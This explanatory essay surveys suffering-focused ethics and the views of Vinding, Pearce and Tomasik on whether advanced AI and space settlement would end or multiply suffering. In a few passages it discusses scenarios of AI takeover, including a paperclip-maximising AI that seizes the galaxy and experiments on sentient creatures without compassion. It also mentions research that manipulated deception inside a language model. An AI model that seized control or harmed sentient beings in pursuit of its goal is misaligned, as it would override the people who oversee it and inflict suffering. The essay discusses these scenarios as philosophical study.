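# Suffering-focused ethics and whether advanced AI would end suffering or multiply it

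## What suffering-focused ethics claims, and Magnus Vinding's case for it

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise reducing suffering, usually severe suffering, over other aims, especially creating more happiness. Its adherents disagree about technology. David Pearce, a British philosopher, expects advanced technology to abolish suffering. Brian Tomasik, the American essayist who coined the term "suffering-focused ethics", and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, fear that artificial intelligence could produce far more suffering than Earth has ever contained. The Danish philosopher Magnus Vinding gives the fullest defence of their shared priority in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), a book he offers free online.

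### The terms

Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, define suffering-focused ethics as the family of views that give "foremost priority" to reducing suffering. A view can be more or less suffering-focused. The strictest well-known one is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering; Pearce holds a version of it. Many people with suffering-focused views reject negative utilitarianism. Jamie Mayerfeld, a political theorist at the University of Washington, argues for a strong duty to relieve suffering but also for respecting people's autonomy. In 1979, the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if that means someone else's death, degradation or unbearable suffering. Knutsson and Vinding also include people who apply the priority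 to public policy but not to private life.

Some suffering-focused views go further and give lexical priority to some suffering, meaning that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The term refers to dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow.

The practical difference between giving suffering a heavy weight and giving it a lexical one is easier to see with large numbers. Vinding imagines a future population of 10³² people, of whom 99.999999 percent are extremely happy. The other 10²⁴ people, more than a hundred trillion times today's world population, live in extreme suffering. Someone who thinks a miserable life counts a thousand times as much as a happy one should still welcome that future, because it holds about a hundred million happy lives for each miserable one. To condemn it, a person would have to give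 misery an enormous weight or hold a lexical view.

The literature calls a future like that an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, uses the researcher Tobias Baumann's definition, which requires severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. A future can meet this definition even if it also contains happy lives. An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. An empty future contains no suffering, so a person can fear one of these outcomes much more than the other, and a policy that lowers one risk may raise the other.

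### Vinding's four arguments

Vinding begins with the ethics of creating new lives. Most people think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one. Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino, two writers on suffering-focused ethics whom Vinding draws on, test this intuition with a thought experiment. A traveller has time for only one trip, either to an empty planet to bring a million happy beings into existence or to another planet to help a thousand miserable beings who already live there. Many people would choose to help the thousand.

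That might show only a preference for beings who already exist, so Gloor and Mannino consider the reverse case. They think most people would rather see a thousand existing people fall from happiness into misery than a million new miserable lives begin. This suggests that possible misery counts in full but possible happiness does not. Since the future could hold vast numbers of beings, preventing their misery would come first in practice even for someone who gives equal weight to the joy and pain of existing beings.

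A critic can agree that rescuing people is more urgent than creating new ones and still think that an empty universe lacks something. David Benatar, the best-known philosopher to argue that coming into existence is always a harm, answers that absent pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to be deprived of it. But that premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, so it will persuade few people who do not already accept it. Vinding does not need Benatar's full position, and he cites a survey as evidence of wider agreement. More than 14,000 people answered the survey, run by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, and the most popular aim for a future civilisation was minimising suffering. The respondents need not have meant that this aim has lexical priority, which would place it above any amount of other goods.

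Vinding also points to factual differences between suffering and happiness. No single event can secure lifelong joy the way a fall can cause lifelong pain. People get used to pleasure much faster than to agony. Even someone who would accept one day of the worst suffering for ten years of bliss, which many would refuse, is trading one day of suffering for about 3,650 days of bliss. These are facts about animals as they evolved, however, and Pearce proposes to change those animals.

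Vinding next argues from a view of happiness that Gloor calls tranquilism, after the untroubled state that Epicurus took to be the highest good. On this view, an experience is bad exactly to the extent that it contains a craving for change. If an experience contains no such craving, nothing could improve it from the point of view of the person having it, so ecstasy, quiet contentment and dreamless sleep have equal value as experiences. Gloor suggests that pleasure seems better than a neutral state because it drives out discomforts people have stopped noticing, such as a tight shoe, thirst or boredom.

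Many readers will object to ranking ecstasy equal to sleep. Vinding replies that a contented person finds nothing missing, and that the objection comes from an onlooker who craves the ecstasy. He also describes a softer version of the view, in which some joys rank above others but any reduction in suffering, however small, outweighs any gain for the happy. To formalize this, he assigns each state of suffering a negative real number and each state of happiness a positive hyperreal number smaller than every positive real. Hyperreals extend the ordinary number line with infinitely small quantities.

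Vinding cites as evidence a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who found that people know many more techniques for escaping bad moods than for bringing on good ones. This finding is relevant to what motivates people, but it does not show that relief is all they gain. Someone who thinks joy is good in itself will reject the premise about craving. Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of experiences, compatible with valuing other things such as achievement. In their introduction, Knutsson and Vinding go further and doubt that anything has positive value for its own sake, though they say their ethics does not depend on that doubt.

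The book's central claim is that nothing can outweigh extreme suffering. Vinding calls this the principle of sympathy for intense suffering and sets two conditions. The sufferer must find the experience unbearable, meaning they cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest, and must judge, if only for a moment, that no good could make up for it. When both conditions hold, Vinding accepts the sufferer's judgment and puts preventing such moments above everything else.

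Vinding's most telling case is Dax Cowart. In 1973, when Cowart was a 25-year-old pilot, a propane explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of his skin. He begged to die, but doctors treated him by force for fourteen months. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he called a happy life, and still maintained that no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through.

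Somebody in rapture might judge, just as sincerely, that the rapture outweighs any agony. Vinding doubts that such states exist, and says that if the two judgements conflict, one should sympathise with whoever is worst off. The writer Katja Grace raised a related worry in 2012: people absorbed in eating potato chips also lose sight of everything else, yet nobody concludes that potato chips matter supremely. Vinding answers that the eater's craving doesn't survive reflection, whereas the badness of agony is in the experience itself, and people forget it only because they can't imagine it when well. Cowart's case supports this answer, since he held to his verdict through calm years. The principle doesn't depend on this, however, and would stand even if a later, happier Cowart had changed his mind. A reader who trusts cool reflection over the judgement of a person in agony therefore has a reason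 to reject it.

Vinding also offers a moral realist case, meaning one on which the wrongness of suffering is a fact and does not depend on anyone's attitudes. It has two premises:

- Suffering is bad by its nature, and whoever undergoes it feels directly that it ought not to occur.
- Extreme suffering has this force to a degree that nothing else matches.

Vinding uses an argument about personal identity to answer the objection that my pain gives only me a reason to act. A man in agony who seeks relief is helping himself a moment later, and that later self is already a different state of consciousness. If his pain gives him a reason to help that later self, Vinding sees nothing to stop the same reason from applying to equally distinct states in other beings.

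That argument would extend reasons to promote pleasure just as widely, so it cannot establish that suffering has priority. Vinding needs the second premise for that, and he concedes that it is harder to defend. He asks the reader to imagine the greatest scientists working in one room for as long as a person burns alive in the next, and expects the reader to stop the research at once. Beyond such cases, he thinks only direct experience can confirm his premises. He also says that a reader can reject moral realism and still accept the rest of the book.

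### Where the chain breaks

The spectrum, or sequence, argument is a well-known objection to lexical priority. Suppose one person suffers torture of intensity 100 on some scale. It seems worse for a thousand people to suffer at intensity 99 for the same time, and worse still for a million to suffer at 98. After 99 such steps, 10²⁹⁷ people have a mild headache. If each step made things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then the headaches are worse than the torture. Anyone who denies this must say which step failed. If happiness can outweigh the mild headaches, then it can outweigh the torture too.

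Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected to such sudden breaks in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. Wherever a lexical view puts its threshold, a tiny addition to the suffering just below it would count for more than any amount of happiness. But Vinding quotes Ord as accepting that a focus on eliminating suffering is a good rule of thumb even for classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, because relieving suffering usually does more good than making happy people happier.

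Vinding has several answers, not all of them compatible. He favours the one that places a real break at the point where the sufferer can no longer consent. He argues that the steps in the example look small because of the scale used to measure them. A spring stretched slightly too far snaps, and a slight increase in heat or pressure on a body might likewise push suffering into a different kind of state. This view is coherent, but it implies, as Vinding openly accepts, that a split second of unendurable suffering is worse than any length of suffering just short of it. He qualifies this in practice, because nobody can tell from outside which side of the line a victim is on, and long intense pain almost always crosses it.

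Other replies avoid a sharp break. Knutsson suggests that levels of suffering may be vague in the way "bald" is: some men are plainly bald, though no single hair makes the difference. Another reply is that the badness of many headaches may level off towards a ceiling as their number grows. The drawback is that, beyond some point, another billion headaches would add next to nothing. Vinding's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes three further essays on lexical views, one of which surveys the forms such a view can take between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering.

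Giving up lexical priority is not free either. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a lexical conclusion from principles that many people find plausible. In outline:

1. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that fall just short of being worth living.
2. Take any population of happy lives, however large. Add enough of those slightly bad lives to it, and the combined addition makes the world worse.
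3. Now swap the slightly bad lives for the tortured ones. By the first principle, that is worse still.
4. So adding the happy lives together with the tortured ones makes the world worse, however many happy lives there are.

The third step assumes that one can compare two outcomes by looking only at the parts that differ. The fourth assumes that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Mogensen cannot imagine giving up either assumption, but he does consider dropping the idea that any two outcomes are comparable. Without that idea, the argument still shows that there is some number of tortured lives that no number of happy lives can outweigh, but it gives less support for welcoming extinction.

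The spectrum argument is an objection to Mogensen's first principle. Someone who accepts that enough slight misery is worse than torture escapes the lexical conclusion, but anyone who cannot accept that is under pressure to find a break somewhere in the chain. Vinding would add that people who believe pleasure can outweigh suffering need an argument too. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, he asks in what sense the pleasure of many people outweighs one person's torture when that person judges that nothing could compensate for it.

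### Would it be better to end the world?

R. N. Smart made the most famous objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. He described a ruler with a weapon that can kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. In a 2010 version that Knutsson and Vinding discuss, Thomas Hurka compares a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache, with no world at all. Negative utilitarianism implies that no world is better, which Hurka calls absurd.

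Many suffering-focused views don't imply that we should destroy sentient life to end suffering, because they include a duty not to kill. Mayerfeld is sure that destroying sentient life would be wrong even if it were painless. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who would do so to an oncologist who gets rid of cancer by killing the patient. Strict negative utilitarians can't appeal to a duty not to kill, because they recognise no such separate duty.

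Vinding defends the strict view by appealing to consequences, arguing that an attempt to end all life would probably fail and leave the world less stable and less compassionate. If it killed only humans, another species or an alien civilisation might spread through the same region of space and treat its victims worse. He also thinks the gap between an empty future and a decent one is much smaller than the gap between a decent future and a terrible one, which makes cooperating with people who hold other values the better choice. These are good reasons not to make such an attempt, but they don't answer Smart's example, in which the weapon is certain to work.

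Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University, argues instead that a similar objection applies to classical utilitarianism, which would, in theory, tell us to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Vinding adds a harsher case, a button that tortures everybody alive for years and then creates a new world with enough pleasure to make up for it. If such cases do not refute classical utilitarianism, Smart's should not refute negative utilitarianism. The comparison is fair, but it helps only against classical utilitarians, since somebody who believes in rights can reject both theories. Vinding grants that, on his principle, it would have been better if the world had never existed, but he considers this a fault of the world rather than of the principle.

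### Astronomical suffering against extinction

Many people already choose between projects that make human survival more likely and projects that make terrible futures less likely. Knutsson asks how to weigh the two without assuming any form of utilitarianism, and he draws on the ethics of risk. Getting an injured stranger to hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians in slightly more danger, but heightening somebody's pleasure cannot. Knutsson argues that exposing people to risk is worst when the possible harm is extreme, they have not consented, others stand to gain, and the gain is a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad.

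Efforts to fill space with happy beings have all of these features. Future people cannot consent. A terrible future would also contain different individuals from a very good one, so its inhabitants would suffer for the sake of a chance at happiness for other people, who never came to exist.

Knutsson then considers whether extinction would be bad because of the deaths, the happy lives that never begin, or the loss of something impersonal, such as a culture or a species. He says the deaths would be terrible in the way any mass death is, and ten billion would be worse than ten million because there are more of them. He does not consider the absence of happy lives a disaster, any more than a lifeless planet is one. He doubts that the impersonal losses matter for their own sake, and even if they did, he would not accept extreme suffering to prevent them.

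His practical rule is that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that reduce the risk of vast suffering or at least do not increase it. This would rule out a programme that greatly improved humanity's chances of survival but very slightly raised the chance of an s-risk. The rule depends on the claim that uncreated happiness is no loss. People who see the end of humanity as a loss beyond the deaths will reject that claim. Knutsson still expects the two camps to agree on much of the work, including some safety mechanisms for AI, preventing great wars and improving political institutions.

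### What Vinding would have altruists do

The practical half of Vinding's book has one chapter on s-risks, alongside chapters on uncertainty, cooperation, non-human animals, promoting concern for suffering, and Pearce's project. He regards preventing astronomical suffering as one of the most promising things anyone can do. He warns that human intuition misjudges scale. People are keener to save ten out of twenty than ten out of a hundred, so they overrate completely removing suffering from a small future compared with modestly reducing it in a gigantic one. He expects space settlement to bring extreme suffering even if the settlers aim at happiness, and concludes that people who share his ethics should not work towards settling space.

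He is more reserved about AI than Tomasik or CLR. In *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016) and *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Vinding argued against the idea that a single system will improve itself and suddenly overtake the rest of the world. He thinks the power to achieve goals is spread across a whole civilisation of people, tools and institutions, and that one machine is unlikely to outgrow all of them together. If so, the future depends on values and politics at least as much as on the design of one AI, and altruists should spread their efforts accordingly. He wrote both texts years before ChatGPT appeared, so they address an older forecast than the ones people debate now. AI could also cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover, since many competing systems could produce suffering on a huge scale.

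Vinding was open about his disagreement with CLR's circle from the start. The Effective Altruism Foundation, from which CLR grew, paid for part of the work on his 2020 book, and he said that several sections explain where he departs from the foundation's approach. When asked that year how he would spend ten billion dollars over a decade, he said he would put most of it into research, because the discussion so far had depended on the speculative views of a few people. He had just founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Baumann to do some of that research.

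Vinding's more recent *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* considers the possibility that nobody can tell whether an action will raise or lower suffering in the long run. He recommends aiming for excellence of character, with deep compassion, readiness to help, and integrity. This advice does not depend on any forecast about AI, so it appeals to people who distrust such forecasts, but it gives little help in choosing between two research programmes.

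## David Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, and the part he gives to AI

David Pearce wants to end suffering by rewriting the genes that make it possible. He set out the plan in 1995 in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online manifesto, and calls it the abolitionist project. The plan covers all sentient life, including wild animals.

In an interview with William Joy, *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025), Pearce described himself as a negative utilitarian who counts happiness only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. Yet he proposes a future of extreme pleasure. He explains that a negative utilitarian wants to prevent boredom, disappointment and even a twinge of regret that life could have been better, and only a wonderful life is free of all of them. He would rather not discuss negative utilitarianism, because the conversation soon turns to destroying the world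 and he loses most of his audience. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he argues that Buddhists, virtue ethicists and classical utilitarians can also support the project of abolishing suffering, as long as their ethics does not require keeping involuntary suffering.

### From mood genes to gene drives

People tend to return to a personal baseline of mood after good or bad events, which Pearce calls the hedonic set-point. He thinks natural selection kept it low because discontented, anxious animals left more offspring. His plan begins with raising the set-point. Parents would screen embryos for genes that favour a high one, and later edit the embryos' genes. Adults would rely on better drugs until gene therapy for mood is available, which he thinks is decades away at best.

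In posts from 2026, collected under the title *January*, Pearce lists about a dozen genes whose modification might make unpleasant experiences less distressing. One of them, SCN9A, regulates sensitivity to pain. He concedes that many genes act together on mood, that a single gene can have several effects, and that upbringing and environment also affect the outcome. The posts include a *Nature* news report from June 2026 on the first precise genome editing of human embryos, which used a technique still far from ready for clinical use.

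Once humans can live without misery, Pearce wants them to extend the change to other animals, and to other planets through what he calls "cosmic rescue missions". People would first have to stop farming animals and fishing. Then they would use gene drives, engineered stretches of DNA that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half. This lets a trait spread through a wild population even if it is a handicap. *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* (July 2026) proposes using gene drives to raise pain thresholds, turn predators into herbivores, and limit births so that starvation no longer has to keep numbers down.

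Pearce added gene drives to his plan after his 1995 manifesto, in which he imagined tiny robots patrolling the oceans. The manifesto predicted that suffering would end first in humans, then in large land animals, then in rodents, and last in an obscure sea creature. Pearce told Joy that gene drives could reverse this order because they spread fastest in species that breed quickly. The last unpleasant experience might then be that of a human who refuses treatment on principle.

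Brian Tomasik admires Pearce, and *The Hedonistic Imperative* helped turn him towards suffering as a cause, but he doubts that anyone will carry out Pearce's plan for wild animals. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Tomasik (2016) points out that people still argue over using gene drives even on mosquitoes, though by his figure this could save more than a million human lives a year. He finds it almost unimaginable that they would take larger risks for insects.

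### Learning without pain

Pain warns us of damage, but Pearce argues that changes between pleasant feelings could do the same. His July 2026 essay imagines a civilisation whose moods run from +70 to +100 on a scale where zero is neutral. A burn might drop somebody from 95 to 70, which would still give them a reason to move their hand. He calls this motivation by gradients of bliss. Uniform bliss would not work, because somebody who felt equally wonderful whatever happened would have no feelings to guide their actions. Pearce compares the gradients to sex, which has peaks and dips but can be enjoyable throughout. He also mentions a more radical option, in which unfeeling devices would warn us of damage instead.

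People who feel no pain are an imperfect test of Pearce's plan. Some mutations in the gene SCN9A abolish the capacity for pain, so they remove the warning of injury along with the unpleasantness. Pearce wants to keep nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, but change how it feels.

Pearce cites Jo Cameron more often than anyone else. A headline in his 2026 posts describes her as unable to feel pain or anxiety because of her genetic mutations. Pearce treats her as a preview of a happier species and suspects that others like her remain undiscovered because they assume, as she did, that their mood is normal. He also says that researchers should study such people for the less obvious pitfalls of being born happy, a fair admission that her case alone cannot settle the matter. A whole population like her would lack the help she can get from people around her who feel pain and worry.

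Pearce himself gives an example of a pitfall, an experiment in which the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain, and blocking the receptor reduces both learning and pain. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change could offset the added sensitivity with a low-pain variant of the gene SCN9A. This might work, but the mouse results are a reason to suspect that pain and learning evolved to share some components.

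Tomasik raises a different problem, that suffering may give a competitive edge, since evolution produced both happiness and suffering rather than gradients of bliss. If so, people who keep the capacity to suffer will tend to outcompete those who give it up, unless a world government prevents this competition. Pearce thinks lifelong bliss was no harder for genes to encode, and that it lost out only because of ancestral conditions. He expects selection to favour it once parents choose their children's genes. But he told Joy that the old genomes will persist indefinitely unless all prospective parents accept editing, so people who can suffer could still compete with those who can't.

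### Enhanced humans, with AI as their tool

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce, a transhumanist, expects humans to carry out his plan, not a digital superintelligence. They would edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to edit themselves further. What he calls "narrow" AI would help by simulating the effects of a genetic change, which the person could then adjust and simulate again. Better software would make people more capable, and they would use their new abilities to improve the software. Chips in the brain would eventually connect people to the software, but the part that feels and decides would remain biological.

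Pearce has since given AI a larger role in his plan. By 2026 he wanted it to advise parents on embryos and to design combinations of genes for lifelong well-being, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. He also expects AI to monitor every cubic metre of the biosphere and wants powerful models to guard the new genomes against tampering. The plan would give great power to systems that, by Pearce's own account, could fill the world with "hedonium" or "dolorium" (matter arranged for the most bliss or the most misery) without understanding what they were doing.

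Still, Pearce told Joy in May 2025 that no AI takeover is coming. Part of his reasoning, given in his 2012 essay, is that a machine without feelings would be poor at reading minds, so cunning humans could outwit it. Even then he thought it safest to stay agnostic about whether machines would ever match people at reading minds. He now says that AI's progress since then blindsided him, and he is very cautious about setting any upper limit on what an unfeeling machine can do. His argument from human cunning is therefore a weak basis for ruling out a takeover.

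### Would a mind that understood suffering end it?

Pearce reserves the term full-spectrum superintelligence for a mind that also feels, and so knows what every experience is like from within. He argues that such a mind would be benevolent. Somebody's agony is a fact as objective as the mass of an electron, and a superintelligence cannot be ignorant of a basic kind of fact. Knowing this fact means knowing how the agony feels, and part of how it feels is that it ought to stop. A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it away without first working out a theory of ethics. A mind that grasped everyone's pain as vividly as its own might respond the same way to all the suffering it could reach.

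Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else hurt. Such empathy wouldn't necessarily make a superintelligence friendly to humans in particular. Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want humans, as meat-eating apes, to continue in their present form.

The argument is weakest in its step from knowing about suffering to acting to end it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that there is any moral truth for a superintelligence to discover, and asks why it should care about such a truth if there were one. Many brilliant people know what animals go through, but that knowledge does not move them enough to stop eating meat.

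Pearce would say that these people do not really know. He says the same of sociopaths, who can tell that their victims suffer but don't care. In his view, anyone who thinks your agony doesn't matter has failed to represent it adequately, and natural selection has given all of us some version of that failure. This answers the example of the meat-eaters, but only by making concern part of the definition of understanding. A machine could predict exactly what a torture victim would do, say or pay to make the torture stop without "understanding" it in Pearce's sense, and that machine would be just as dangerous. So even if he is right about full-spectrum minds, his argument doesn't establish that the most powerful minds will be of that kind.

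Pearce's July 2026 essay makes the argument harder to sustain. He predicts that superintelligences will choose to remain ignorant of suffering, because understanding it deeply would drive anyone insane. In 2012 he said that a mind ignorant of such experiences could not count as superintelligent. The two claims could be reconciled if these minds first end suffering and then forget it, but someone would still have to understand suffering well enough to end it, and do so without going insane.

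Pearce has no wish to know firsthand what a cluster headache is like, yet he urgently wants to prevent them. This suggests that someone can be motivated to prevent suffering without deeply understanding it. Tomasik's example of meat-eaters suggests that people can also understand a good deal about suffering and still not be moved to prevent it. Tomasik also wonders whether people who had never known depression or serious pain would care less about others' suffering, though he allows that richer emotional lives might make them more compassionate.

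### Why Pearce thinks digital computers cannot feel

Pearce is confident that the machines will remain tools because of his answer to the binding problem, the puzzle of how separate processes in the brain give rise to one unified experience. Different groups of neurons respond to edges, colours and motion, yet a person sees a single red ball rolling past. Brain damage can undo this, as in people with simultanagnosia, who can see only one object at a time.

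Pearce believes that physical matter is fundamentally made of experience, so he wants to explain why some of that experience combines into minds. He doesn't think that connecting tiny experiences is enough. More than a billion people in China can communicate without becoming a single subject, however much they do it, and he sees no reason why 86 billion neurons, as textbooks describe them, would become one either.

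Pearce's solution comes from quantum mechanics. A superposition, in which a system combines several possibilities, is a single state and not a collection of parts. He argues that if the neurons handling colour, shape and motion enter a superposition, the experience is unified too. An ordinary computer works because it keeps its ones and zeros separate. Pearce says that even if each of them were replaced with a speck of experience, running any program at any speed would still produce only separate specks, with no subject to feel pleasure or pain. He draws the same conclusion about language models and a complete digital copy of a human brain.

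Physicists object that interaction with a warm, wet environment destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. One of them, Max Tegmark, estimated that this takes about 10⁻¹³ seconds in the brain, whereas neurons operate over milliseconds, around ten billion times longer. Pearce accepts even shorter lifetimes, below 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, and grants that most people would consider the objection decisive. But he proposes that experience consists of an extremely rapid sequence of these superpositions.

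Pearce proposes a test using interferometry, which detects the wave-like behaviour of matter through the patterns that overlapping waves produce. He predicts that a future version, applied to the nervous system, will find patterns that perfectly match the structure of conscious experience. A clear mismatch would refute him, while a match, though astonishing, would show how brains achieve unity without ruling out that other systems could too.

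Functionalists reject an earlier step in the argument. They hold that a mind depends on how its parts interact, not on what they are made of, so silicon chips could replace neurons one by one without loss of experience. A functionalist can say that we experience the red ball as one thing because the brain uses its colour, shape and motion together to guide one body and produce one report, and that a computer could do the same. Functionalists think this explanation is complete, but Pearce thinks it leaves out the unity we feel.

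Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, questioned Pearce about digital sentience because the issue matters so much for what altruists should do, and because many of them treat digital sentience as a foregone conclusion. Pearce agrees that the issue is important. He told Joy that if classical computers can support unified minds that feel pleasure and pain, the abolitionist project as he conceives it "would be transformed". Gene editing would not help such minds, since they have no genes.

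### What the evidence says about current AI

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has used its Digital Consciousness Model to try to estimate how likely AI systems are to be conscious. *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model* describes how experts judged whether 2024 language models, humans, chickens and ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, had each of more than 200 properties that might indicate consciousness. The researchers then used a statistical model to calculate what those judgements imply under thirteen perspectives on what consciousness is.

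In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller and colleagues (2026) started each perspective at a one-in-six probability of consciousness. For the 2024 language models, the median result ranged from 0.02, on perspectives that stress biological likeness or physical fields, to 0.57, on one that stresses cognitive complexity. The combined figure was about 0.08. The researchers caution that the starting probability was largely arbitrary, so the direction of change is more informative than the final figure. The evidence counted against consciousness, but Rethink Priorities describes it in its summary as far weaker than the evidence against ELIZA. It also concerns models such as Claude 3 Opus, which later systems have long since surpassed.

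*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows how much the probability depends on theory. Its framework divides weight among five levels at which a system might be described. With equal weights, an optimistic reading of the evidence about language models gives a probability of 0.397, and another reading gives 0.005. Under the optimistic reading, changing only the weights moves the probability from 0.793 to 0.099. Pearce's "exceedingly low" credence also depends on theory. It follows from his physics of binding, so discoveries about a model's abilities would be unlikely to change it.

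According to *The State of AI Consciousness Research*, amplifying deception inside a language model reduced its claims of consciousness to 16 percent of responses, and suppressing deception raised them to 96 percent. This makes it unlikely that the claims merely reflect what users want to hear, though models may have learned to make them from human writing. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic inserted a concept into a model's internal activity, and the model reported an intrusive thought before it had written anything about the concept. That result is harder to explain as imitation, but a system can monitor its own states without feeling anything.

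Pearce expects future versions of Claude to get better at this kind of introspection but says they will still be zombies, the philosophers' term for things that behave like conscious beings but have no experience. This is in tension with his argument that experience must have effects in the brain, since otherwise people could not talk about it. If a zombie can also report on its inner states, such reports are weaker evidence that experience causes them. Pearce can reply that machines learned to talk this way from humans, but Lindsey's result does not fit that reply well.

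Tomasik thinks that even a sceptic should plan for the possibility of being wrong. If digital minds outnumbered animals by a million to one, and there were only a one in a thousand chance that they could feel, the expected number of feeling machines would still be a thousand times the number of animals.

### Centuries or decades

In May 2025 Pearce predicted that suffering would last at least several more centuries, for political and commercial reasons as well as technical ones. The scandal over the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became babies, had stalled the editing of future children. Cultured meat was slow to reach the shops, and factory farming was still spreading. Even after these problems were solved, humanity would have to agree to re-engineer nature.

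By 2026 Pearce was asking whether AI could abolish suffering within decades. In the July essay, he writes that AI could in principle bring a civilisation of superintelligence, very long life and extreme happiness within reach "later this century and beyond". But he remains pessimistic, now more because of politics and the danger of war than because of the science.

Tomasik also expects the delay to matter because he thinks machines will, more likely than not, replace most biological life on Earth within a few centuries. If so, on Pearce's slower timetable, biological suffering would end only when little biological life was left, and whether all suffering had ended would depend on what the machines could feel.

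## Brian Tomasik's essays on how AI and space settlement could multiply suffering

Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's light. A civilisation that settled space could capture far more and use it for computation. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, written in 2011 and last updated in 2019, Brian Tomasik argues that this would multiply suffering unless the computations contained very little suffering for their size. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

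Tomasik studied computer science and worked on Microsoft's search engine before co-founding the organisation that is now CLR. His ethics is close to Vinding's. According to *Brian Tomasik*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he holds that no happiness can outweigh suffering so bad that the sufferer would withdraw consent to it.

### Wild animals, simulations and subroutines

Most wild animals die in pain soon after birth, so Tomasik regards spreading nature as spreading suffering. Settlers could spread nature by terraforming a planet such as Mars (making it habitable) or by sending capsules of simple life to distant planets. He thinks terraforming may not matter much, because it would take at least thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred at most, and digital minds do not need breathable air.

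Simulations worry Tomasik more. An accurate enough model of an animal might feel what the animal feels, and a powerful civilisation would have many reasons to run such models. A superintelligence might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn how common aliens are. An AI preparing for war might simulate huge numbers of battles before choosing a move, much as game-playing programs do now. Accurate predictions would require simulating the fighters in detail, which might make them able to suffer.

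Suffering subroutines are processes that do a useful job inside a larger system and, as an unintended by-product, have something like pain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), which Tomasik wrote as a conversation between himself and a sceptic called Alice, gives the example of an AI trying to improve its understanding of physics. It might split the problem among many research teams and give more computing power to the ones that do well. The teams would need some signal of success, which could be a small pleasure, as in Pearce's gradients of bliss, or a brief relief from constant discomfort. If both designs worked about equally well, a little concern for welfare at the design stage could prevent a great deal of suffering.

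Alice objects that the parts of one AI all serve the same goal and so have no need to compete or suffer. Tomasik answers that processes in a human brain may compete even though they serve one person, and that a process might suffer without competing. He concedes, however, that a machine built for a task would presumably enjoy working at it as hard as possible, unlike humans, who evolved to dislike exertion because it burns energy.

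An AI that cared nothing for humans would still have uses for simulations and subroutines. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as it can. It would end wild-animal suffering wherever it went by wiping out the animals, but Tomasik points out that an AI clever enough to take over the galaxy would have to do science, run mines and factories, and coordinate the robots that worked in them. It might experiment on feeling creatures, with no compassion to restrain it. He does not conclude that it would always be worse than a humane AI. In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, he suggests that a paradise full of simulated humans might contain more suffering subroutines than a galaxy of paperclip factories, because human brains are complicated and have fairly intelligent parts.

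### What he thinks makes a process conscious

Tomasik does not think consciousness is an extra ingredient that some physical systems have and others lack. He compares "conscious" to "table". Some objects are plainly tables, a boulder on a beach is one to a slight degree, and no hidden fact determines whether the cases in between count as tables. If consciousness had switched on all at once during evolution, two wholly unconscious parents would at some point have had a fully conscious child, which he finds hard to believe because brains change so little in one generation.

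Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this view to programs that learn from reward. Such a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour according to how far the result differed from what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value the program predicted for its old situation, V(s′) is the value it predicts for the new one, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive δ means things went better than expected. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in bursts of dopamine in the midbrain. Tomasik concludes that today's programs share, in simplified form, some of the operations that matter to an animal's welfare, and so deserve very small but nonzero moral concern.

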